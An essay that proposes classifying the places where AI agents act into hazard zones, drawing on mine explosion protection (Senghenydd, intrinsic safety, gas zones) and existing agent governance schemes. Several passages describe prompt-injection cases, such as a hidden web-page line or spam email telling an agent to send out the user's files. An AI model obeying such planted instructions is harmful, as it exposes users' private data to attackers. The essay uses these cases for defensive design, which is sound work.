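# Deployment zones for AI agents: what explosion protection can teach about where agents may act

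## Where the idea comes from and what is proposed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting through tools. A tool is anything that lets the system change the world outside itself, such as a command line for running code, an email account, a payment service or the controls of a pump. Deployment zones would determine where such an agent may act. Each place would have a class based on how often it is in a state where one wrong action could cause severe harm, and only agents certified for that class could act there. The idea comes from explosion protection, the branch of engineering that determines which electrical equipment may go into refineries, chemical plants and coal mines.

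A made-up case shows the need for deployment zones. A company has an agent that clears out duplicate records. In a folder of test data, its worst mistake takes someone ten minutes to fix by restoring a copy. Then the company gives the agent a credential (a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of a right to act) for the live customer database. The agent itself hasn't changed, but the same mistake may now destroy records that nobody can recover.

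Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains nothing important. A month of good behaviour there is evidence about the agent, but not about how much harm an error would do elsewhere.

Prompt injection widens the gap. Agents read web pages, emails and documents, and an attacker can hide instructions there that the agent may follow as if its user had given them. Suppose a web page contains a hidden line telling any agent that reads it to send out the user's files. An agent that can only write summaries will, at worst, write a strange summary. If the same agent can also send email, it may send the files out. A restriction based only on the underlying model's capabilities treats these two cases alike, so judging the agent alone cannot settle where it may act.

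Engineers who work around flammable gas have always had this problem with much simpler machines. A light switch is harmless in an ordinary kitchen but may be lethal in one full of gas. These engineers start from the fire triangle, the principle that a fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and cannot start or continue without all three. Every technique for protecting electrical equipment removes at least one of them, as the trade publication EEPower explains in *Intrinsic Safety 101*. In a coal mine, the oxygen has to stay because miners need to breathe. The fuel comes from the coal itself, which releases about 300 cubic feet of methane per ton by the estimate of Bossert (1987), in *Process Control in Hazardous Locations*. Ventilation can dilute the methane but not eliminate it, so engineers have to remove the source of ignition.

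### The explosion at Senghenydd

On 14 October 1913, an explosion in the western workings of the Universal Colliery at Senghenydd, South Wales, killed 439 men and boys, according to *Universal Colliery Explosion Senghenydd 1913*, a history from the Northern Mine Research Society. A falling stone also killed a rescuer who was fighting the fires. The explosion remains Britain's worst mining disaster.

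Much of the inquiry was about the signalling bells. The Colliery Guardian (1914), the trade's weekly paper, described them in its account of the chief inspector's report. The mine had over a dozen sets of signalling gear, each with an electric bell, a battery of six to nine dry cells giving about 1.5 volts apiece, and two bare steel wires running along the roadway about a foot apart. To ring the bell, a man pressed the wires together or laid a knife or a file across them, and there was a spark every time he broke the contact.

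People had assumed that such a weak current was harmless, and counsel for the owners argued this. The chief inspector of mines, Richard Redmayne, was astonished that the management had taken the risk. In his view, sparks from an electric bell had "beyond reasonable doubt" caused an explosion at Bedwas Colliery only the year before. A mines inspector had sent a circular about that explosion to owners across South Wales.

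Nobody has ever established whether the bells caused the Senghenydd disaster. Redmayne thought that a heavy roof fall had probably released a large volume of gas. The Colliery Guardian reported that he saw two likely sources of ignition, sparks from the signalling wires and sparks from the falling rock. He suspected the wires enough to have them tested, but he could not rule out the rock. Some later accounts of the engineering are less careful. Bossert, for example, wrote that both the 1912 and the 1913 explosions "were attributed to" the signalling system.

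In January 1914 Robert Nelson, the government's electrical inspector of mines, tested a Senghenydd bell at a rescue station. He ran it from nine dry cells at 13½ volts and rubbed a knife edge along the wires until the gas ignited. Below that voltage the gas did not ignite, and he believed that the battery in use at the suspected spot had never exceeded 9 volts. Nevertheless, according to The Colliery Guardian's summary of his evidence, he told the inquiry that the margin between 9 and 13½ volts was altogether inadequate, because a fault in the bell or the installation might raise the current and longer tests would produce ignitions at lower voltages. The apparatus had complied with the regulations, and in his opinion the experiments proved that the regulations were not strict enough.

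### Which sparks ignite gas

R. V. Wheeler, chief chemist to the government's Explosions in Mines Committee, tested the question with proper experiments. He filled a small wooden box with methane and air, closed one end with oiled paper so that an explosion could burst out, and made and broke the signal circuit inside. With the Senghenydd bell and no other resistance in the circuit, three dry cells were enough to ignite the gas. They supplied 4.5 volts, a third of what Nelson had needed. Wheeler then added resistance to represent long runs of wire, and The Colliery Guardian printed his results for a mixture of 8.2 per cent methane, which is close to the most easily ignited mixture.

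| Resistance in the circuit | Voltage at which the gas ignited | Current (amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell only (10 ohms) | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Bell + 10 ohms | 7.5 | 0.40 |
| Bell + 20 ohms | 10.5 | 0.35 |
| Bell + 30 ohms | 16.5 | 0.40 |
| Bell + 50 ohms | 22.5 | 0.35 |

A mile of the signalling wire had a resistance of about 13 ohms. So 9 volts, the figure Nelson accepted for the colliery, was more than enough to ignite this mixture with three-quarters of a mile of wire in the circuit. This refutes the argument that the bells could not have caused the disaster, though it does not show that they did.

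One likely reason the earlier tests missed it is that they included too few attempts. When Wheeler worked the contacts by hand near the limiting voltage, it took 30 or 40 attempts to ignite the gas. When a motor made and broke the circuit, the gas caught at the first or second attempt. Ten attempts by hand without a flame therefore showed very little about whether a circuit was safe.

The table also shows that voltage is a poor measure of the danger, since voltage rises fivefold over the five rows while the current hardly changes. Wheeler concluded that there was little risk below 25 volts if the current stayed under 0.30 ampere.

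Even that figure holds only for a particular bell, because bells differ in inductance. The coil in a bell's electromagnet stores energy in a magnetic field while current flows. When the circuit breaks, the field collapses and drives a brief surge of voltage across the gap, often many times the voltage of the battery. Wheeler compared the Senghenydd bell with one lent by W. M. Thornton, a professor of electrical engineering in Newcastle. Both had a resistance of 10 ohms, but the Senghenydd bell, with an inductance of 0.344 henry, ignited gas at 4.5 volts, while Thornton's, with 0.135 henry, needed 7.5 volts.

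Wheeler and Thornton later worked out the relation between inductance and igniting current together, in a Home Office study reprinted in The Colliery Guardian's *Electric Signalling in Mines* (1916). They wound the same magnet with different numbers of turns and measured the smallest current that would ignite the gas when they broke the circuit quickly. This current fell from 0.82 ampere at 0.27 henry to 0.09 ampere at 2.00 henry. The product of the inductance L and the igniting current i stayed between about 0.17 and 0.22 throughout. When they broke the circuit slowly, ignition depended on the stored energy, ½Li². Thornton had told the Senghenydd inquiry that the eye was no guide to which sparks were dangerous, and that some quite big ones would not explode the most inflammable mixture.

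Once researchers knew what made a spark dangerous, they could work out how to make it safe. Thornton proposed adding a by-pass, or shunt, to the bell circuit, and argued in *The Limiting Conditions for the Safe Use of Electricity in Coal Mining* (1914) that this could remove the risk of ignition altogether. Wheeler's tests gave the claim considerable support. Thornton's bell had ignited gas at 7.5 volts from dry cells, but with one version of the shunt fitted it needed 22.5 volts. With wet Leclanché cells, an older kind of battery whose internal resistance limits the current, Wheeler could not ignite the gas even at 34.5 volts, the most he had.

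Ordinary bells were also "over-powered", as The Colliery Guardian (1915) put it in a comment on Wheeler's work, drawing far more current than they needed to ring. A simpler method was therefore to choose the bell's resistance to suit the battery, so that even a dead short between the wires would draw less than the igniting current. The Colliery Guardian reported that one bell wound with brass wire instead of copper met this condition on a 25-volt wet battery, and still rang with more than 200 ohms of extra resistance in the circuit. Some ordinary bells were dangerous at 3 or 4 volts. The law at the time capped signalling at 25 volts, and Wheeler and Thornton saw no gain in safety from lowering the cap to 15.

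This is the origin of intrinsic safety, a form of protection that keeps a circuit's energy too low to ignite the surrounding atmosphere, even after specified faults. The miner can still make sparks by shorting the wires, but safety no longer depends on how he behaves.

This does depend on having tested the right thing, as an experiment by the colliery chemist Thomas Watts shows. *Investigations into a System of Electric Bell Signalling for Use in Collieries* (Watts, 1914) describes his attempt to make the spark safe by connecting a condenser, which absorbs electrical energy, across the signal wires. He used coke-oven gas, which ignites more easily than methane. Without the condenser, two cells caused an explosion. With it, he rubbed the wires together repeatedly on ten cells and nothing happened. But miners often signalled with a file, so Watts soldered a piece of steel file to one of the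 wires, and the gas exploded at the third cell. A condenser ten times as large made no difference. When he removed the file, ten cells again caused no explosion. He could not explain the result and rejected the arrangement as useless.

### From the bell to the zone

The technique spread slowly. *Intrinsic Safety Rules OK for Process Instrumentation (Part 1)* (Hutcheon, 1982) dates the first certificate for intrinsically safe equipment above ground to 1936 and the first formal standard to 1945. The method became well established only in the 1960s.

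Certification does little without a rule that says where certified equipment is required. The US Bureau of Mines began publishing test requirements in 1911 and gave its seal to equipment it judged "permissible" in gassy mines, but for decades it could only advise. Yenchek and Homce report in *U.S. Bureau of Mines/NIOSH Mining Electrical Safety Research* that mines still widely used unapproved equipment into the 1920s, and that 499 people died between 1910 and 1924 in disasters and fires ignited by electrical apparatus.

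The modern industrial scheme supplies that rule by dividing the work, with the site operator responsible for classifying the place. *ATEX equipment and explosive atmospheres*, from the national safety regulator HSE, explains that British employers must sort any area where an explosive atmosphere may occur into zones, by how likely that atmosphere is and how long it is likely to last. *Equipment and protective systems for use in potentially explosive atmospheres*, from the engineering institution IET, assigns this job to people who know the plant: a process or chemical engineer, a control and electrical engineer, and the person who runs the plant day to day.

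The manufacturer, who may never see the plant, has the equipment certified for a category of use and marks it accordingly. Regulations then tie the categories to the zones, as set out in HSE's *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources*. An electrician with a plan of a refinery's zones can tell from the mark on a pressure gauge where it may be used. This spares the manufacturer from having to study the refinery and refinery staff from having to take the gauge apart.

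### The proposal for AI agents

Under the same scheme for agents, the operator of a place where agents act, such as a database, a payment system or a water works, would classify it by how often and for how long it is in a hazardous condition, meaning that one wrong action could cause severe harm. The developer would have the agent certified, together with its tools and limits, for a stated class of place. The agent would carry its certificate in a form that computers can check, and the operator's systems would issue a credential only if the certificate covered the zone. This report calls the scheme zone-based gating. The record-clearing agent could then work freely in the test folder with a certificate for that less hazardous zone, but would get no credential for the live database until it held a certificate covering that zone too.

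Nobody appears to have published a standard that does all this for AI agents. The analogy with explosion protection is also awkward in places. The hazardous condition corresponds to the explosive atmosphere and the wrong action to the spark, but oxygen has no obvious counterpart, unless it is the credential. The author of a prompt injection may read the safety rules and look for a way around them, whereas methane does not adapt to safety measures. Wheeler could measure an igniting current to two decimal places, but there is no such number for a customer database. Each part of the industrial scheme therefore has to be justified separately, and some parts may work for AI agents while others fail.

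The proposal depends in large part on whether anyone can classify the places where agents act. Gas leaks from known valves and disperses by known physics, so an engineer can mark the hazardous zone on a plan and expect it to stay accurate for a while. The hazard in a computer system depends on what data the system holds and what else it connects to, and an administrator can change both in an afternoon.

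The other question is whether anyone can limit an agent's effects. The brass-wound bell was safe because its resistance capped the current whatever the miner did. If something comparable can cap what an agent does, regardless of what it decides or who has tampered with its instructions, a certificate could mean roughly the same for an agent as for a pressure gauge. Otherwise, the certificate is only a prediction that the agent will behave well, and that kind of assurance was never enough to allow a spark near the gas in a mine.

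## How industry classifies hazardous places

To classify a site, an engineer first lists the flammable materials on it, then looks for every point where one of them could get into the air. Published tables give the relevant properties of pure gases. Reupke and Zeeuwen point out in *Area Classification as a Tool for Risk Assessment* that mixtures and powders may need laboratory tests, because a powder's grain size, moisture and even age affect how it burns.

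Gas and air explode only in certain proportions. Ethanol vapour must make up at least 3.1 per cent of the air, its lower explosive limit, before a flame can spread through it. This figure comes from an example data sheet in CSIRO's *Managing Hazardous Areas (HA) Technical Guide* (2024), which Australia's national science agency wrote for its own laboratories. Above an upper limit, the mixture has too little air to burn. In *Explosive atmospheres* (2020), the main standard for classifying gas hazards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) advises engineers to treat a mixture above the upper limit as explosive anyway, since it can readily become so.

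### From leaks to zones

The engineer then grades each source of release. A continuous release goes on all the time or for long periods, like the vapour from the liquid in a vented tank. A primary release happens now and then in normal operation, for example when someone takes a sample or a relief valve opens. A secondary release, such as a leak from a well-maintained pump, is not expected in normal operation and would be rare and short.

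With adequate ventilation, a continuous release usually produces Zone 0, a primary release Zone 1 and a secondary release Zone 2. Dust has parallel zones, numbered 20, 21 and 22. HSE lists the hours in the table as the most common figures.

| Gas zone | Dust zone | Explosive atmosphere | Hours a year | Typical places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Present continuously, for long periods or frequently | Over 1,000 | Vapour space of a vented tank; inside of dust-handling equipment |
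| 1 | 21 | Likely now and then in normal operation | 10 to 1,000 | Around a vent or sample point; beside a powder-filling point |
| 2 | 22 | Unlikely in normal operation, and brief if it happens | Under 10 | Around a well-sealed pump; a milling room where leaked dust can settle |

The rest of the site is non-hazardous. The hours are unofficial, and HSE considers a purely qualitative judgement adequate for most situations. CSIRO tells its staff to assume that an explosive atmosphere is likely if there is any doubt.

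Ventilation can change the zone. In CSIRO's example of a laboratory, a chemical spill is a secondary release whether the solvent stays on the floor or runs into a drain trench. The floor is Zone 2 because the room's ventilation clears the vapour, but the trench is Zone 1 because the air there hardly moves and the vapour would linger. HSE's *Technical input on ventilation effectiveness for area classification guidance EI15* recommends enough ventilation to keep the average concentration in an enclosure to a quarter of the lower explosive limit. This is generally sufficient for Zone 2, but the engineer still has to check for confined or cluttered spots near the leak.

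The design of the equipment matters just as much. *How big should Zones be, if there at all?* (Swords and Oseman, 2018) gives an example from German guidance on sampling a flammable liquid indoors. A sealed sampling system in a ventilated room needs no zone. Open sampling produces a Zone 2 of negligible size if there is an extractor at the sampling point, and a Zone 2 of half a metre if there is only general room ventilation. With natural ventilation, it produces a tiny Zone 1 and a Zone 2 extending another 2 metres. The liquid and the job are the same in every case, so an operator can often get a milder classification by improving the plant. Reupke and Zeeuwen complain that engineers too often treat the releases as fixed and go straight to drawing zones around them.

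Engineers next work out how far the gas spreads, using either dispersion equations or ready-made diagrams from an industry code. The result is a three-dimensional zone. Most solvent vapours are heavier than air, so the Zone 2 in CSIRO's laboratory covers the whole room but only up to 0.3 metres above the floor. Around the outlet of an exhaust flue, the zone is a sphere with a radius of 3 metres. Swords and Oseman cite American measurements near a pool of volatile fuel in a gentle breeze. Detectors found vapour at ground level about 30 metres downwind, but none at a height of 46 centimetres, even as close as 9 metres from the pool.

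Finally, the engineer records the results in drawings and data sheets. Each row of CSIRO's sheet covers one source of release and lists its grade, the material, the temperature and pressure, the ventilation, and the zone and its extent. Anyone who later disagrees with a boundary can see which source it belongs to and what the engineer assumed.

### Sparks and hot surfaces

The zone number depends on how often gas is present, but not on which gas it is. Equipment also needs the right gas group, which reflects how easily a spark ignites the gas, and the right temperature class, which limits how hot its surfaces may get.

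In industries other than mining, the gas groups are IIA, IIB and IIC. CSIRO gives propane as a typical gas for IIA, ethylene for IIB, and hydrogen and acetylene for IIC, the easiest to ignite. Laboratories assign a gas to a group by one or both of two measurements. One is the smallest current that ignites the gas, which Wheeler measured for the mine bells. The other is the widest gap in a casing through which an explosion inside will not ignite the gas outside.

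Some gases also ignite on a hot surface without any spark. The temperature classes T1 to T6 cap the surface temperature of equipment at 450, 300, 200, 135, 100 and 85 °C, and the cap has to be lower than the gas's ignition temperature. Propane ignites at 450 °C by CSIRO's figures. T1 equipment may get that hot, so propane needs T2 or better. Diethyl ether ignites at 175 °C, so it needs at least T4.

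Gases need separate ratings for sparks and hot surfaces, because a gas that ignites easily from one may not ignite easily from the other. Hydrogen is in IIC, the group most sensitive to sparks, but a surface has to reach 560 °C to ignite it. Tetrahydrofuran, a common solvent, is in the less sensitive group IIB but ignites at 230 °C. A room that might contain both needs equipment marked IIC because of the hydrogen and T3 because of the solvent.

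### The calculation behind the zones

Hours matter because an explosion needs gas and an ignition source at the same moment. Suppose that sparks strong enough to ignite the gas occur at random, at an average rate of *s* per hour, and that the gas is present for *H* hours a year. Then:

expected ignitions per year = *H* × *s*

Suppose a piece of equipment makes one such spark every 10,000 hours. In a place with 10 hazardous hours a year, the upper limit for Zone 2, it would cause an expected 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001 ignitions a year, or one in 1,000 years. In a place with 1,000 hazardous hours a year, where Zone 0 begins, it would cause an expected 0.1 a year, or one in 10 years. Over a plant life of 30 years, the chance of at least one ignition is about 3 per cent in the first place and 95 per cent in the second.

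To make the second place as safe as the first, the equipment would have to spark a hundred times less often, or once in a million hours. That is 114 years of continuous running, so nobody could confirm that rate by watching one device. Small risks also add up across a site, so 1,000 places like the first, each with its own equipment, would average one ignition a year.

Real spark rates are hard to know. Fossan, in *Explosion risk on offshore and onshore facilities*, concludes that the choice of ignition model can affect a risk analysis more than the uncertainty in any other part of it. Comparisons between places are more reliable than the absolute numbers. The place with 1,000 hours will have a hundred times as many ignitions as the place with 10, as long as the spark rate is the same in both.

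The formula also treats a spark as instantaneous. A surface that stays hot for hours is more dangerous, because gas may arrive while it is hot. If a leak and a hot surface each last 10 hours, the expected number of coincidences is double what it would be for a spark. *A risk-based approach to hazardous area classification* (2016), from the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, therefore accounts for how long both the release and the ignition source last. It also accounts for how often people are within range and how vulnerable they are, and uses the resulting risk to set the outer boundary of Zone 2.

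The simple formula assumes that gas and sparks occur independently, so that a spark is no more likely while gas is present than at any other time. This is often roughly true. A loose connection in a lamp usually has nothing to do with a leaking pipe joint ten metres away.

But sometimes one breakdown causes both the leak and the spark. Imagine a pump that fails once in ten years and leaks for an hour each time. At the spark rate above, the formula gives one ignition in 100,000 years. If one failure in a hundred also makes the motor spark into the leaking gas, the true figure is about one in 1,000 years. The US National Electrical Code, as reproduced in Solar365's *505-Class I,Zone 0,1, and 2 Locations*, therefore includes in Zone 1 places where a breakdown could release gas and simultaneously turn electrical equipment into a source of ignition, even if gas is rarely there otherwise.

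This assumption would be harder to defend for AI agents. An attacker can time a prompt injection to trigger the wrong action when a place is hazardous, and the number of hazardous hours would then badly understate the risk.

### What the zones leave out

A zone number measures only part of the risk because, as HSE points out, it does not account for the consequences of a release. A leak beside a remote tank gets the same zone as a leak beside a crowded workshop if both happen equally often and clear equally fast.

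Even small amounts of gas can do serious damage. British guidance once covered only sites with more than 50 litres of flammable material, without making clear whether this meant liquid or vapour. Reupke and Zeeuwen calculated that 50 litres of gas could form about 1,000 litres of explosive mixture. If this ignited in a closed room 10 metres square and 5 metres high, the pressure would rise by 0.016 bar, which they say is enough to break windows and bring down many typical brick walls.

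If the consequences are important, HSE recommends better equipment or stricter control of what people do in the zone, and generally advises against simply enlarging the zone. Reupke and Zeeuwen propose grading ignition sources by frequency as well, and examining the consequences when the combination of zone and ignition source is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable.

| Grade of release | Continuous ignition source | Frequent | Infrequent | Very infrequent |
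|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Explosion | Unacceptable | Unacceptable unless consequences are low | Acceptable |
| Primary | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Assess the consequences | Acceptable |
| Secondary | Assess the consequences; probably unacceptable | Assess the consequences | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Non-hazardous | Acceptable, but examine catastrophic releases | Acceptable, but examine catastrophic releases | Acceptable | Acceptable |

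Catastrophic releases appear in the bottom row because ordinary classification excludes them. HSE leaves burst vessels and ruptured pipelines to other methods, such as a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through a process and asks what could go wrong at each point. Reupke and Zeeuwen say one reason for the exclusion is that people often assume a very large cloud will reach an ignition source whatever the operator does. A site can therefore have a correct zone plan that does not protect it against its worst accident.

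Classification also fails where an ignition source is always present. Some refinery and petrochemical processes, such as cracking hydrocarbons to make ethylene, use heaters with open flames. If a pipe leaks close to the furnace, the gas will reach the flame or a surface the flame has heated, so certified lamps and switches nearby will not prevent ignition. HSE gives the same warning about processes that handle a liquid above its ignition temperature, such as some hot-oil circuits. For both, it says safety should come from very sound pipework and from quickly detecting and isolating any pipe that fails.

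### Where to draw the boundary

Two competent engineers can follow the procedure and still assign different zones. Reupke and Zeeuwen warn that guides give very different zones and extents for supposedly similar sources, partly because their authors had different industries in mind. Swords and Oseman reviewed examples from various national codes and found no visible trend in the differences.

The codes disagree on how many hours a year an explosive atmosphere must be present for a place to be Zone 0. Swords and Oseman report that Dutch guidance sets the threshold at 10 per cent of operating time, which is close to HSE's 1,000 hours for a plant that runs all year, while German guidance sets it at 50 per cent. A tank on such a plant with explosive vapour for 2,000 hours a year would be Zone 0 in the Netherlands and Zone 1 in Germany. Swords and Oseman say that neither threshold is wrong, since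 each is part of its own country's approach to managing risk. Still, a device certified for Zone 1 could be exposed to an explosive atmosphere for up to 4,380 hours a year under the German threshold, more than four times as long as under HSE's.

Safety bodies also disagree about very small leaks. HSE counts a gas cloud of less than 0.1 cubic metres as a zone of negligible extent, which needs no protected equipment. The Energy Institute's code for petroleum sites has no such category, and its least strict classification is a Zone 2 of less than a metre. The first edition of the Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers' *Hazardous area classification of natural gas installations* put zones even around low-pressure pipework in the open air, but the second allows for zones of negligible extent.

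Some of the worst over-zoning came from copying an example out of context. An earlier edition of the international standard gave the example of a tank vent with a Zone 1 reaching 3 metres. According to Swords and Oseman, engineers in drug and food factories applied this to small vessels that vented into production rooms, and classified whole rooms as Zone 1. For the solvents typical of these factories, German rules require a zone that large only when liquid enters the tank at 450 cubic metres an hour, and the small vessels rarely filled at more than 15.

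Swords and Oseman work for an engineering firm that designs such factories, so they may favour small zones. But they cite measurements from the German food industry's accident insurer, which has to pay for injuries. When a tank was filled with 68 per cent alcohol at 40 cubic metres an hour in still air, the vapour 10 centimetres from the vent reached only 90 per cent of the lower explosive limit, and at one metre it reached 12 per cent. At least for this liquid, a 3-metre zone would have been far too large.

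Drawing a zone too large costs money. In the experience of Swords and Oseman's colleagues, electrical work for a gas hazard area costs about four times as much as a standard installation. Too large a zone can also undermine the rules, as HSE illustrates with an aircraft hangar. Someone proposed to make the hangar Zone 1, although people there would rarely use fuel above its flash point, the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite. The floor needed regular sweeping, but a floor-cleaning machine certified for Zone 1 was hard to find. One option was to write an exception into the instructions so that staff could regularly use an ordinary machine.

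HSE advises against this. It recommends classifying the hangar more realistically and issuing special instructions for the rare occasions when someone uses the more volatile fuel. The cleaners can then use an ordinary machine on most days without breaking a rule, and the strict precautions apply when there may be vapour. With a standing exception, staff would get used to taking an uncertified machine into Zone 1 and might well do so on a dangerous day too.

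The cost of certified equipment can also tempt operators to draw zones too small. Because certified lift trucks are expensive, HSE expects many employers to try to justify leaving storage compounds unzoned, and it accepts that this may be reasonable in some stores where trucks do little work. It also suggests that inspectors check whether an operator has moved a zone boundary to exclude places where the operator cannot control ignition sources.

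## Classifying the places where AI agents act

Anyone who wants to divide the places where AI agents act into zones must first define what makes a place dangerous. A gas detector can show whether a room contains an explosive atmosphere, but no instrument can detect danger in a customer database.

Under the proposal, a place is in a hazardous condition when one wrong action there could cause severe harm. A whole computer system is too broad to count as one place, since a credential that only allows reading a database allows much less harm than one that allows emptying it. OpenAI warns in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Each place to be classified is therefore a system together with the actions a credential allows in it. Gas engineers similarly assign a zone to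 open sampling of a liquid but none to sealed sampling of the same liquid.

A wrong action is anything the agent's credential allows that the operator would not want. The agent might take one because it made a mistake, misunderstood a request or followed a prompt injection. To classify a place, an assessor picks the worst such action and works out what would happen if the agent took it now.

It makes more sense to count everything an agent could do before someone stopped it as "one action" than to count each step separately, because small harms can add up. Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to £5. One wrong refund is trivial, but at one a second the agent could pay out £18,000 in an hour.

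### What to measure

Gas zones are classified by how often the hazard is present. This works less well for computer systems, because many are either always hazardous, like a payment system that can lose money at any hour, or never hazardous, like a folder of invented test data.

Some places are hazardous only some of the time, and backups then have much the same effect as ventilation. If a company copies its database every hour and has checked that the copies work, a mistaken deletion loses at most an hour's entries. As far as deletion goes, the database is hazardous only when the backups fail. But backups don't help if the agent sends the data to a stranger.

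Severity needs a scale. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adapts one from an American military safety standard.

| Category | People | Environment | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or direct harm | Significant, irreversible damage | Significant loss |
| Critical | Mental or physical harm through incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination; serious errors affecting many people | Significant, reversible damage | Considerable loss |
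| Major | Injury or serious errors affecting a few people | Reversible damage | Moderate loss |
| Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm | Minimal damage | Negligible loss |

Khlaaf ranks each hazard by combining these categories with five grades of frequency, from frequent to improbable. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the frequencies, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. This gap is a reason to measure the place separately from the agent. A company can find out how many hours its backups were down last year even if nobody can say how often the agent will go wrong.

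The scale only partly accounts for reversibility and for how many people an action reaches. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) sorts agents into five levels by what they can do, from working only on supplied text to making final changes in official records. The top two levels differ in how hard an action is to undo. A case note that a caseworker can still amend is at level 4, and a submitted filing that takes a formal appeal to reverse is at level 5.

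Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. A human approver may make a wrong payment less likely, but does not make the money easier to recover. A place therefore should not be put in a milder class because a human approves the actions there, though that approval may be a good reason to let an agent work there.

Reversibility also has a time limit. An operator can correct a wrong chlorine dose at a waterworks in seconds, but the correction doesn't help people who have already drunk the water.

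Reach is hard to measure because harm spreads through connections. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from four other countries, describes a purchasing agent whose output other agents gradually come to trust without checking. An assessor who looked only at the purchasing system on the first day would have missed the other agents that later depended on it.

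The last candidate is the amount of untrusted content that enters a place, such as emails from strangers or comments on a website. Such content makes wrong actions more likely but not more harmful, so in the fire triangle it affects the spark and not the gas. It still belongs in the classification because the operator of the place controls it and the agent's developer may know nothing about it. The best precedent is the temperature class, which equipment must satisfy in addition to the zone. A place for agents could similarly have one rating for hours and severity and another for exposure to untrusted content.

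### What existing schemes classify

Several published schemes already limit where or how AI systems may operate, but they classify different things.

Khlaaf starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an autonomous system is designed and authorised to operate. Khlaaf extends this idea from driverless cars to general AI systems, using five categories: the field of application, the people involved, how harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through the combinations and list the hazards of each. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that misses tumours on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples of it.

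Khlaaf argues that testing a general model for every conceivable task is intractable, and points out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, never a "generic" vehicle. This supports the basic idea of zoning. However, Khlaaf's scheme requires a new assessment for each use of each system. Gas zones avoid much of that work because one classification of a room applies to every lamp and motor used there.

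Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, sketch a system that checks conditions as the agent works. The first layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and the rules, the second checks the state of the world, and the third controls the agent's movements. They argue that no single layer can do all three jobs, because the information each one needs becomes available at a different stage.

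The second layer is close to zone-based gating. It determines whether the agent is certified to act under current conditions, including the physical environment, sensors, context such as the time of day, authorisation, and social rules such as privacy. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot told to visit three rooms. Staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit, so the robot may use it only below a set speed. Even when the layer allows an agent to act, it limits the agent's autonomy, its tools and how long it can work before the next check.

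In this scheme, a room's classification applies only to the present moment and depends on the system's estimate of what is going on. This is more precise than a yearly average, but a wrong estimate gives a wrong classification. Bensalem and colleagues also list changes in the surroundings since certification as an open problem.

A governance framework for financial firms, built around Microsoft 365 agents, uses the word "zone" to classify agents. Its classification guide, *Zones and Tiers*, dates from May 2026 and is not a regulator's standard. Zone 1 is for personal agents, Zone 2 for agents shared by a team, and Zone 3 for agents that serve the whole organisation or its customers. Zone 3 has the highest risk and the strictest rules, the reverse of the numbering for gas zones.

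A firm gives the agent 0, 1 or 2 points on each of six factors: the sensitivity of its data, its number of users, the business impact of a failure, external access, regulatory scope and data sources. A total of up to 2 points puts the agent in Zone 1, 3 to 6 in Zone 2, and 7 or more in Zone 3.

When points are added up, the total can be low even if the score on one factor is dangerous. An agent that scores 2 for customer data and 0 for everything else would be in Zone 1 based on its total. The framework corrects this with automatic triggers, one of which puts any agent with access to customers' personal data in Zone 3. Any scheme that adds up scores for places would need similar triggers. The six factors also leave out whether the agent can change data or only read it.

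The framework assigns each agent to only one of these zones. It classifies places separately, as development, test or production environments, and a Zone 3 agent may pass through all three. It therefore has no way to classify the record-clearing agent as suitable for the test folder but not for the live database.

The European Union regulates AI by intended use. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed the obligations for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the obligations apply from 2 August 2028, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote.

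Classifying by intended use works poorly for general agents, because a customer can give the same agent both recruitment and billing tasks. The law firm Paul Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, reports that under draft guidance from the European Commission, providers of agentic platforms would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts, or meet the high-risk duties. An agent's legal class would then depend partly on its provider's paperwork, which does not stop the agent from acting in a dangerous place.

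### The Rule of Two and the fire triangle

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) contains the closest relative of the fire triangle. Meta names three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these within a session. If the task requires all three, someone must supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions, or there must be another reliable check.

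Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing a prompt injection, an instruction to forward the user's private emails to the attacker. The attack works because the assistant reads spam (A), can open the inbox (B) and can send messages (C). The developer can prevent it by letting the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, by denying it access to private data, or by requiring a person to check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient.

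As with fire, removing any one side is enough, so a developer can keep the two that the task needs. But Meta's rule covers only the worst outcomes of prompt injection, while the fire triangle applies to every fire. Meta says the rule does not deal with agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, if the record-clearing agent reads only the company's own data, it has B and C without A, so it complies with the rule but can still destroy the live database.

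The sides are also harder to remove completely. A mine with no methane cannot have a methane explosion, but a "trusted" sender's account may have been stolen. Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

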